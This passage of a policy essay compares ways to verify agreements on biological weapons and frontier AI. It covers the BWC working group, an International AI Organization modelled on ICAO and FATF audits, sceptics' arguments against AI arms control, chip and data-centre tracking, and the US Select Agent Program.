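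The chairman's draft of 1 October 2025 recommended another working group instead of an inspection system. The group would develop verification measures and consider on-site checks, compulsory declarations, investigations and possibly a new international agency. It would therefore discuss most of the mechanisms in the 2001 protocol. The draft also encouraged states to try out verification measures with companies and report the findings, which could produce better evidence about trade secrets than more predictions would.

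A week before the chairman issued this draft, the United States appeared to change its position. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel found both enthusiasm and strong scepticism among BWC experts about AI's usefulness, but nobody who thought it could fill the gap alone. Some increasingly doubt that true verification is possible. Fluegel advised treating the speech as a political opening and not dwelling on its technical content.

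The proposal still had little technical content. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes the event that American officials held in Geneva on 15 December 2025 to explain it. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve synthesis screening (checks on orders for DNA). He did not mention verification until his last paragraph, and he did not connect it with AI. The officials avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain confidence in it. The United States submitted no working paper on the subject to that month's session.

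Most of DiNanno's examples would help governments regulate their own laboratories, so the proposal ended up closer to the American position of 2001 than Trump's speech had suggested. AI could still help inspectors. Software that compared declarations with publications, purchases and shipping records might help them choose which of several thousand sites to visit, a large improvement on choosing at random. Access to data is a bigger obstacle than the ability of the models. The software would need private companies' records, and a state with something to hide will not supply them. Rival states would also have to trust whoever built the system and chose its data, which is hard to imagine if a single government did both.

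### What was still open in December 2026

The working group failed to finish its report in December 2025 and scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026. According to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), there was a clear consensus by February that the 2027 review conference should set up the new verification group, but delegations disagreed about its scope. Some insisted that only legally binding measures could work, while others saw a role for voluntary ones alongside them. The United States wanted verification to cover Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy or convert any they have. Some other states wanted it to extend to Article X, on sharing biology for peaceful purposes. Under that wider version, a country might have to justify refusing an export licence.

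On 21 August 2026, delegations accepted a Dutch compromise on what the new group would discuss. A United Nations transcript of the meeting shows that the wording follows Article I in listing prohibited activities, then agents and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. By that evening, states had agreed on 93.5% of the whole draft, either formally or in informal talks.

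That percentage makes the draft look closer to adoption than it was. Every agreement was provisional until states adopted the whole report, and the chairman had set aside some of the hardest subjects, including trade sanctions and whether the new bodies should decide by consensus. On 17 August the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the verification section. Iran and Russia had both objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. Under the consensus rule either could block it, as could any state that wanted to protect a weapons programme.

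Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told the same session that he was optimistic about December. He also warned, according to the United Nations transcript, that without an agreement the whole process could implode and several years of work might have been in vain. The tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, had not opened as of 5 December. UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* lists it for 7–11 December 2026.

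CBW Events reports that, with failure possible, individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. It bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession, so investigators working under it would examine alleged attacks but not secret production. Even if the session succeeds, inspectors are still a long way off. Under the October 2025 draft, the new verification group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless states called a special conference sooner. In August the chairman suggested looking for decisions that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately.

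## The case for certifying national regulators

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body checks national regulators instead of private laboratories. This approach would have suited Tucker's proposed Biosecurity Convention. Supporters want to keep the legal compulsion and secrecy of national regulation while giving other states better evidence than a government's own assurances.

### The proposed International AI Organization

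In August 2023, a group of academics and policy researchers, two of them at Microsoft, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than firms or AI projects (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). They worried that governments would relax their rules to help their own firms compete, and that a model from a country with weak rules could do harm anywhere.

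The IAIO would first set common standards. In the version the proposal sketches, each state would have to license:

- the development and release of AI models above a compute threshold, with 10²⁴ operations as an example;
- the firms that train such models, which would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had obeyed earlier rules;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, whose operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms or projects.

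Before training a model, a developer would have to give its national regulator details of the plan, including the data, training procedure and hardware. The IAIO would then judge whether the state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them.

IAIO staff would deal mainly with the national regulator. Trager and colleagues consider this a major advantage over an inspectorate like the IAEA, because knowledge of a developer's algorithms and training methods would stay with its own government.

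Setting the standards might still reveal some secrets. To choose a sensible compute threshold, for instance, the IAIO would need to know how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computation, which depends on the best current algorithms. A government could recommend a stricter threshold without explaining why, but the other members would have to take the recommendation on trust.

Certified states would use trade to put pressure on uncertified ones. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and they could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. The export ban looks much more practical than the import ban because a chip is a physical object that only one owner can have at a time. A customs officer can't tell by inspecting a drug or a car which AI model helped to design it, and people can use a foreign model over the internet.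 Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products.

An excluded state might also complain that the bans broke trade law. If trade law covers AI, Trager and colleagues expect the bans to survive because the main agreements allow measures that protect life, health or essential security. The World Trade Organization would probably consider how important the aim was, how much the ban contributed to it, how much trade it restricted and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Public safety is clearly an important aim, and an agreed international standard would make the bans look less like disguised protectionism. The import ban seems most vulnerable on its contribution to safety, because a government will struggle to show that it makes anyone safer if customs officers can't identify the banned goods.

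The proposal's most original feature is a duty to enforce. Punishing a violator usually hurts the punisher too, so each government hopes another will do it. Under one version of the proposal, a state could get its certificate only by writing the trade bans into its own law. The bans would then apply automatically to any state that lost certification, and governments that wanted to spare the violator would have to organise to change the rules. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of one key market could lead others to leave in turn. They also cite a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely than others to have their intended effects.

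The IAIO would have no authority over AI that a state builds under its direct control for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues excluded such AI because arms control is slow and because private firms were doing most of the advanced work. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. The exclusion would not exempt a commercial model that an army later buys, since the model would already have gone through licensing. But a government could move a commercial project under military authority to avoid the rules, and the IAIO would have no right to inspect it. Certification therefore does very little to address the threat that Mahley emphasised in 2001, a government running its own secret weapons programme.

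### One state from application to loss of certification

Norland is a hypothetical middle-sized country with two AI developers and five large data centres. It imports all its chips and sells most of its AI services abroad. Norland applies for certification because its biggest customers have stopped buying from uncertified states.

Norland's parliament passes the three licensing laws and the bans on trade with uncertified states. The country has few specialists who can evaluate a frontier model, so it asks the IAIO to monitor the two developers on its behalf, a service the 2023 proposal includes for such countries. The IAIO would do the technical work and Norland would impose any penalties. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared his agency's inspections to a lift company's, and pointed out that a certificate from the building's owner would be less credible. Certification could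 therefore involve international inspection for a country like Norland, but at its own request.

Assessors then arrive to examine the regulator. Reviews by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, show how much work this can involve. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026) reports that officials from six FATF members and a regional body spent three weeks in Canada in November 2025. They held more than 80 sessions, interviewed roughly 700 people from government and private firms, and produced a 400-page report. In Norland, the assessors might ask the regulator how often it had checked a data centre's customer records, then ask the data centres the same question. A regulator that did little actual oversight would find it hard to hide that across so many interviews.

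Norland passes, and its developers can buy chips from other certified states and sell to them. Three years later, a new government halves the regulator's budget. A data centre rents several thousand chips to an unlicensed developer, and the regulator finds out but does nothing. At the next review, the IAIO reports that Norland's laws still meet the standard but its enforcement does not.

If the IAIO followed FATF's practice, it would give Norland a list of reforms and a deadline. If Norland missed the deadline and lost its certificate, the other members' laws would require chip exporters to stop deliveries and importers to stop buying Norland's AI products. The developer that obeyed every rule would suffer along with the data centre that didn't, which is unfair but gives law-abiding firms a reason to lobby for a competent regulator.

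Norland could regain its certificate. Côte d'Ivoire went through a similar process in finance, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). FATF put the country on its "grey list" of states under increased monitoring in October 2024 and agreed an action plan with it. In June 2026 FATF decided that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed the plan, which allowed a visit to check that the reforms were real, and in October it took the country off the list.

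But Norland would keep the chips it already had, and anyone who had copied its models would keep the copies. The threat of losing certification should work best on a country that still needs chips, since one with a large stock has much less to fear.

### What aviation audits have achieved

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, is one of the main models for the IAIO. It audits each state's system for overseeing airlines, airports, aircraft and air navigation, and publishes how far the state complies with ICAO standards. The audits cover both the state's rules and how it implements them, such as how it issues licences and resolves safety problems. If a state seems unable to oversee its operators, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern".

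ICAO can't ground an airline, so other governments impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration itself assesses foreign regulators against ICAO standards, and if a regulator fails, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. A country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

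States that fail an audit can also get help. As Trager and colleagues recount, after ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training there, and other countries donated courses. ICAO later reported that the safety concern had been resolved.

In support of this model, Trager and colleagues point out that there were 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944, the year ICAO's founders signed its treaty, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. This is weak evidence that ICAO's audits improve safety, because aircraft, engines, navigation and pilot training improved greatly over the same 75 years and would have done so to some extent without ICAO. Comparing countries' accident rates before and after a failed audit would be more informative.

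Aviation is also easier to regulate than AI. A crash is public and everyone wants to avoid one, whereas a developer may be able to hide a dangerous test result. An aircraft from a banned airline is easy to recognise at the airport. Trager and colleagues also concede that the great powers' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation.

### What financial reviews have achieved

FATF is probably the closer comparison, because it also judges how governments supervise private firms whose misconduct is hard to see. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains that FATF gives each country two sets of ratings. Technical compliance measures whether the country has the laws, institutions and powers set out in FATF's 40 recommendations. Effectiveness measures how well the system works in practice, against 11 outcomes that FATF rates high, substantial, moderate or low. A moderate rating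 means that the country needs major improvements.

Jurisdictions were rated much higher for their laws than for their effectiveness. FATF (2022) summarised its reviews of 120 jurisdictions and found that 76% had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But only 10% had effective supervision, and 97% had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. For company ownership, which criminals often hide through anonymous shell firms, 52% had adequate laws but only 9% were substantially effective.

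Part of this gap may exist because FATF updated the ratings for laws when a country made progress after its review, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original reviews, which went back as far as 2013. A country that had improved on both would have got credit only for its laws. That seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between 76% and 10%.

More recent figures show the same pattern. NGM's *About the FATF* quotes an annual report in which FATF put technical compliance above 75% in all major areas of its work. In *State of Global AML compliance*, Shufti, which sells compliance software, converted FATF's ratings into average scores of about 78% for laws and 19% for effectiveness. Shufti's averages are not directly comparable with the shares of countries in the 2022 report. Poor countries do worst. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed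 in the least developed countries were rated low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

Many governments seem to pass laws for show. FATF itself complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to legislation instead of focusing on results. Transparency International's *Glass quarter full?* observes that progress too often follows a scandal or precedes a FATF visit. Governments would be tempted to do the same under an IAIO, so a certificate based on legislation alone would be close to worthless.

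FATF has responded by rating effectiveness separately and giving it more weight in the current round of reviews. As a result, FATF is fairly good at exposing laws that nobody enforces, but it has had much less success in getting governments to enforce them.

An IAIO would have to turn such ratings into a decision on whether to certify each regulator. If it had required effective supervision and states had performed as they did in FATF's 2022 figures, it would have certified about 12 of the 120 jurisdictions. Cutting off trade with the other 108 would be so expensive that members would press for an easier test. The problem may be less severe for AI because far fewer states have firms that can train frontier models. The system could tolerate many weak regulators elsewhere if those few states had strong ones, but it would then depend on those states accepting decisions against them.

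### When the state under review is a leading power

FATF published its latest review of the United States on 1 December 2026. Its ratings make an odd comparison with those it had given Canada two months earlier:

| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors' visit | November 2025 | March 2026 |
| Recommendations fully or largely met | 36 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Outcomes rated high or substantial | 6 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
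| Follow-up | Regular | Enhanced |

ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that US law enforcement impressed FATF, including with 6,441 money laundering convictions between 2021 and 2025. The main weakness was the difficulty of finding out who really owns American companies. According to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), FATF rated the country "Low" on this and gave it three years to correct its main deficiencies.

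Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but the rules meant to apply it exempted companies formed in the United States, an exemption that FATF criticised. In August 2026, five months after the assessors' visit, the Treasury repealed the reporting requirement for US companies (Fitzgerald, *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies*, 2026). Either the Treasury was not worried about a bad rating, or other considerations outweighed that worry. The more serious challenge was domestic. Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting* describes a lawsuit in which nearly two dozen states argue that the government has illegally repealed an act of Congress.

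The biggest weakness in the case for certification is that a certifier would probably have little leverage over the most powerful countries. Foreign banks may examine transactions more closely when a country is on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list, which is slow and costly for a small economy. Few banks could risk treating the United States that way. FATF's lists also have no legal force of their own over American banks, whose duties come from US law, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains. An AI certificate would probably run into the same problem. A country with a huge home market and the best models could ignore a bad review for years, and a ban on its models might hurt its customers more than the country itself.

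The American case is more reassuring about bias, since critics can reasonably suspect that FATF's reviewers, who come from other governments, go easy on powerful members. The reviewers put the United States, the most powerful member, under stricter follow-up than Canada and faulted a policy that its government was still pursuing. The consequences are less even-handed than the ratings. In late 2026, FATF's blacklist, its most serious category, consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF also suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, exactly a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although that decision concerned membership, not a rating.

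Politics would probably interfere more with assessments of AI regulators. Neither American nor Chinese officials would welcome assessors from the other country at their own regulator, because even a regulator's files could reveal what the leading developers were doing. Mixed teams, a common method and published reports would give some protection against an unfair assessor, but less against a governing board that wanted to shut out a rival.

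Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Those states might refuse to join without this influence, but it would also help them block a finding against themselves.

### Chip agreements and clubs of allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, online July 2025) proposes a related plan that would rely on chips alone for leverage. It starts with national rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the example threshold in the IAIO proposal. Companies would notify their government before training such a model and report on their security, data centres and safety tests. They might eventually need permission to train a model and to release it.

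An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with private companies.

This avoids the problem of recognising AI in imported goods. Chips are also unusually easy to control, because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in their supply chain. By comparison, Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. The agency would eventually try data-centre audits and inspections too, which puts the plan partway between certification and international inspection.

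Belfield makes clear that the scheme depends heavily on computing power remaining the main source of progress. If better algorithms let developers do far more with fewer chips, or if developers could spread training across many small sites, the case for the scheme would be much weaker. A chip ban is also a poor threat against the states that control the supply, and it would stop deterring any state that learned to make its own chips.

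Both plans depend on there being national regulators that can be certified. Belfield's starting point included Executive Order 14110, which set reporting duties for American developers until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. US plans for an AI regulator therefore affect certification as well as American firms.

Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could found the IAIO without waiting for everyone else, then use their trade policies to attract others. Allies would share technical secrets more readily and could agree on standards faster. But countries outside the group would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate. A trade ban that exempted political friends would also be harder to defend under trade law than one that any state could escape by regulating properly.

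Allies might also skip the central body and recognise one another's licences. There is a precedent in aviation, where Chinese law accepts foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences if the foreign requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. An AI developer that had satisfied the British regulator might not have to repeat the same tests for the Japanese one. This would save money and scarce expertise. But it would make every member dependent on the group's weakest regulator, so the allies would still need some way to check on each other.

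Mutual recognition would most help governments that already trust one another. The United States and China have much more reason to doubt each other's regulators, and neither would learn anything from an arrangement among the other's allies. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the fifth and last phase of the allied project.

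## The case that neither route restrains a rival state

Two American papers from the summer of 2026 argue that neither a treaty nor national law will restrain a rival's AI development. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, but argues that no single government controls the development of more capable models. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and treat shared rules as a trap for the countries that obey them.

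Their case combines four claims, which count against national law and treaties to different degrees:

| Claim | Against domestic regulation | Against a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves little to inspect | Weak, because a regulator can demand records from firms it knows about | Strong, unless the dangerous work needs large sites |
| Rivals will defect | Only if the aim is to restrain other countries, which national law does not bind anyway | Strong |
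| AI's benefits make restraint politically unstable | Strong for limits on development, weak for reporting duties | The same |
| Countries where courts enforce the law bear more of the cost | Strong if the rules slow firms down, since foreign competitors have no matching duty | Strong if cheating goes unseen or unpunished |

### What outsiders could see

Koonin orders technologies by how easily outsiders can detect dangerous work. Nuclear weapons are the easiest of his three cases to detect because they require enrichment plants, reactors and test sites, which satellites, seismometers and air samples can pick up, and materials from supply chains that other states can watch. Biology is in the middle. The laboratory may be small, but its staff may have to order recognisable DNA sequences, run large trials on people or animals, or vaccinate their own side before an attack.

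Training a dangerous AI model looks from the outside like training a commercial one, and anyone with the finished model can copy it in seconds. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Someone could train it on rented cloud computers, and an observer could not tell the work from weather forecasting.

Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote that part of their article.) An inspector who counts chips learns how much computing a country could do, but not what the country uses it for.

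For the largest projects, though, Koonin goes too far in concluding that there is no facility to inspect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its electricity supply is easy to see from space. Even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels.

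The narrow chip supply chain that Belfield's plan relies on also helps. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all of the advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. The paper cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78%) to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, still have no known owner.

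Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At a plausible rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A data centre just under 10 megawatts could therefore train a model covered by Belfield's rules in less than a year, and satellites might miss it.

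A government could also split the work among several innocuous-looking sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that the growing success of such decentralised training is a problem for verification. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models come to need less computation, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

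Koonin's ranking seems to merge two stages of AI that differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. Training the largest models is probably easier to detect than making a biological weapon, which Lacey says takes very little space. Copying and using a finished model is harder to detect than either. A treaty on training would give inspectors something to inspect for as long as the best models needed very large sites, but it would do little about smaller models or stolen copies.

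### Why a rival might break the rules

Even perfect inspection might not restrain a rival state. Koonin argues that states comply with agreements only while doing so demands little of them, and he cites the climate agreements and repeated violations of the chemical and biological weapons treaties. He says nuclear non-proliferation slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, and worked only where the United States and its allies kept up the pressure. He expects AI to be harder to control, because the leader gains military as well as economic power. But slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was a considerable achievement, and many supporters of an AI treaty would be content with a similar result.

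Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control helps to separate this problem from the difficulty of inspection. If inspectors were certain to notice every attempt to cheat (τ = 1), the condition for a stable deal would become

δS ≥ δλG − k

Suppose a secret project has an even chance of success (λ = ½) and costs almost nothing extra. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever G, the gain from success, is more than twice S, the value the deal saves the two sides. A government that expects AI to decide the next war will put G very high, and better inspectors will not dissuade it from cheating. But if it also expects an unrestrained race to end in catastrophe, it will put S very high too, and the deal may still hold.

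Dodge and Hochberg add that a treaty would bind the United States and China unequally. They say American companies would more or less obey it because treaties have the force of law in the United States. In China, they say, politics takes precedence over law, and the Communist Party would make sure that nobody complied. They think the Chinese government wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, and partly because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down.

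How much a rival's cheating matters depends on which risk one fears most. In a hypothetical case, the United States and China would each train ten frontier models a year without a treaty. They agree to train five each, but China secretly trains seven. The United States is now two models behind a rival it would otherwise have matched, so an official who mainly fears Chinese superiority would regret signing. But the world has 12 new frontier models instead of 20, so an official who mainly fears an accident with any powerful model might sign again.

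The historical precedents support Dodge and Hochberg's argument less than they suggest. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but also say that the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. That was a failure of enforcement, which neither better inspectors nor better national laws would have fixed. The Soviet biological weapons programme might have been a better example of secret cheating, but the treaty it violated had no inspectors, so the programme is also one of the main arguments for inspection.

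Their contrast between law-abiding and lawless states is also too neat. The American repeal of company ownership rules suggests that the United States does not always keep to shared standards, and China does regulate its AI companies. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments, and that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. This shows that Beijing could make its firms obey a treaty, but not that it would. The existing rules serve the Party's interest in controlling what the public reads, while a limit on frontier models might not serve its interests.

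### Whether voters would accept restraint

Most countries gave up little of everyday value when they agreed not to build nuclear weapons. Limits on AI development could deprive them of better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose such limits until some government drops them. A national licensing law would face the same opposition as a treaty.

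Public opinion in the United States currently favors regulation. The historian Niall Ferguson, a colleague of Koonin's at the Hoover Institution, cites a poll in which 76% of Americans said AI needed regulation. He also reports that almost 80% of Trump voters wanted more regulation (Ferguson, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Koonin replies that people object mostly to how companies use AI and to its energy needs, and seldom to the United States staying at the frontier.

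That distinction may not hold in practice. According to Ferguson, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Residents who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills still slow AI development if a company had planned to train models there.

### What the sceptics recommend

Despite his pessimism, Koonin partly agrees with the supporters of national law. He would require frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to make them available confidentially to a designated government body. He rejects requiring approval before release, but sees merit in supervisors who, like bank examiners, stay in continuous contact with a firm and can require it to reduce a risk. He would also spend public money on protecting critical infrastructure and on interpretability,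 the study of what happens inside AI models.

He doubts that supervisors would have as much power over AI firms as over banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer could move abroad or publish its model. Moving may be harder than he implies, because a frontier developer needs chips, electricity and customers. Dodge and Hochberg report that a letter from the US Commerce Department in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from public release.

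In foreign policy, Koonin wants the United States to stay in the lead and seek narrow agreements, for example against using AI to design biological weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Few people want these uses, so a ban might keep its political support. He also calls such agreements more verifiable, but this is doubtful, because a state could break the ban on weapons design using an ordinary model in an office, which would be much harder to detect than a giant data centre.

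Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to act alone and pressure its allies where necessary. It would deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea chips, manufacturing tools, cloud computing, software and talent, and develop its own AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on the key supplies will have a half-life of five to ten years.

They admit that the present controls leak. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of public tenders found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

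Dodge and Hochberg say that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, yet their own policy requires officials to know where the chips go. Their best defence is probably that an embargo doesn't have to be complete. If a fifth of the chips get through, the rival still goes without the rest, and the United States has not had to limit itself in return. But export control is a form of domestic regulation, so if it works, national law can restrain a rival that needs something the regulating country and its allies control.

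American policy has moved some way in this direction. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) The Commerce Department also tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China could still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip under licence.

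### Whether fewer rules make a country safer

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should drop its own rules and race if no rule can restrain a rival. Abiri argues that this idea depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that safety rules slow developers down substantially, and that getting ahead adds more security than hasty development removes.

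Abiri notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This shows that rivals quickly match a particular model, but the leader may have a better one by then. In September 2026 President Trump claimed a lead of at least a year. That is a politician's boast, but a country can stay ahead for a long time even if each advance puts it only a few months ahead.

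The evidence that rules need not slow firms down comes largely from other industries. Abiri observes that the median US review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. The reformed review was faster than the old one, but having no review might have been faster still. Baidu's six-month wait is good evidence that China regulates AI, but it also suggests that rules can slow firms down, and a delay of that length matters in a race where leads last for months.

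Abiri is most convincing on security. A developer that races ahead without safeguards may produce a model that helps people build biological weapons or break into computers, and a rival or a criminal may steal it. Rules on testing and on protecting models from theft reduce these dangers whatever China does. Some of these rules also help preserve the lead that the sceptics value, and Koonin wants better protection for models. These points do not settle the choice between national law and inspection, and Abiri calls for early, verifiable constraints without endorsing a particular regulatory approach.

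### Fear of a rival as a reason to verify

A government that refuses to slow down because its rival might not do the same has reason to want better information about that rival. If it could see that the rival was keeping to a limit, its own firms would have a weaker case against accepting one. Without that information, each side may race out of fear of the other. Abiri describes this as a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. This is a reason to value verification, but not evidence that it is possible.

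Ferguson thinks China has a motive to negotiate because it is behind, which is the same fact that makes Dodge and Hochberg suspicious. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up in nuclear forces, but Ferguson believes China needs talks now because it has reason to fear a pre-emptive American attack. He wants the United States and China to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found serious flaws in widely used software. But a government that signs because it is behind may lose interest once it catches up, so his argument better explains why China might join an agreement than why it would stay in one.

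So far the two governments have agreed on much less. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The incident channel was not yet working by mid-November, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems.

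This record fits the sceptics' view that great powers will not agree to limit AI development. It doesn't show whether China would cheat, as they predict, because there is no limit for China to break. The closest thing to a limit came in Shenzhen in November, when, according to Bessent, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this, so neither government can hold the other to a text.

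## Can a regulator see what biotechnology laboratories and suppliers do?

Even critics of an AI treaty, such as Koonin, expect a government to be able to supervise firms on its own territory. Biology offers a long-running test of that expectation, because US agencies have registered and inspected work with the most dangerous microbes since 2003. The agencies know a great deal about a few hundred laboratories, but their best-known failures involved live anthrax that its owners believed was dead and a laboratory that had never registered.

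### How the Select Agent Program works

When someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, federal rules on dangerous pathogens mainly covered transfers between laboratories. Congress extended them to possession and use in 2002, much as Bolton had urged other countries to do. The Federal Select Agent Program has enforced these rules since 2003. Within it, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture handles those that threaten animals or plants.

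Select agents are the microbes and toxins on an official list, including the poison ricin and the causes of anthrax, smallpox, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease. *Registration and related security risk assessments*, a regulation in the eCFR, bars anyone from possessing, using or transferring a select agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies.

Taking an agent off the select agent list frees scientists from paperwork, but the regulator can then no longer see their work with it. In *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), CDC proposed to drop three kinds of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from animals, because they rarely kill and antibiotics work against them. Hundreds of commenters wanted at least one of the three removed, mostly to make livestock vaccine research easier. One commenter objected that hospitals would probably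 stop reporting laboratory exposures.

A university that wants to study anthrax has to tell the programme which rooms it will use, what it will do there and who will have access. The FBI checks each person's records. Inspectors visit before the university receives a certificate, which it must normally renew at least every three years. It also needs approval to ship an agent to another laboratory, to add a room or to carry out certain high-risk experiments. The programme approved 960 changes to registrations in 2024. The regulator seems to keep its list of this small group of sites accurate, although Mahley doubted that anyone could do so for a full list of biological sites.

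| The programme in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations at the end of the year | 230 |
| People with approved access | 8,902 |
| People refused access | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Organisations referred for a possible fine | 1 |
| Security matters passed to the FBI | 14 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |

These figures work out at one inspection per organisation about every 14 months. Under the 2001 protocol, a declared plant in the made-up country described earlier would have had a random visit about once every twenty years. American inspectors can also arrive unannounced.

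The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025 but has not published the number of inspections it carried out that year. It twice told an organisation to fix a serious problem urgently. A lapse in federal funding limited its staff and operations for six weeks in the autumn, which is a risk for any regulator that depends on annual funding.

Only 17% of the registered organisations, about 39, are commercial firms. Most of the others are universities and public laboratories. The programme is therefore good evidence that a government can closely supervise a small, known group, but it covers little of the biotechnology industry, because most firms don't handle listed agents.

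### What the checks find

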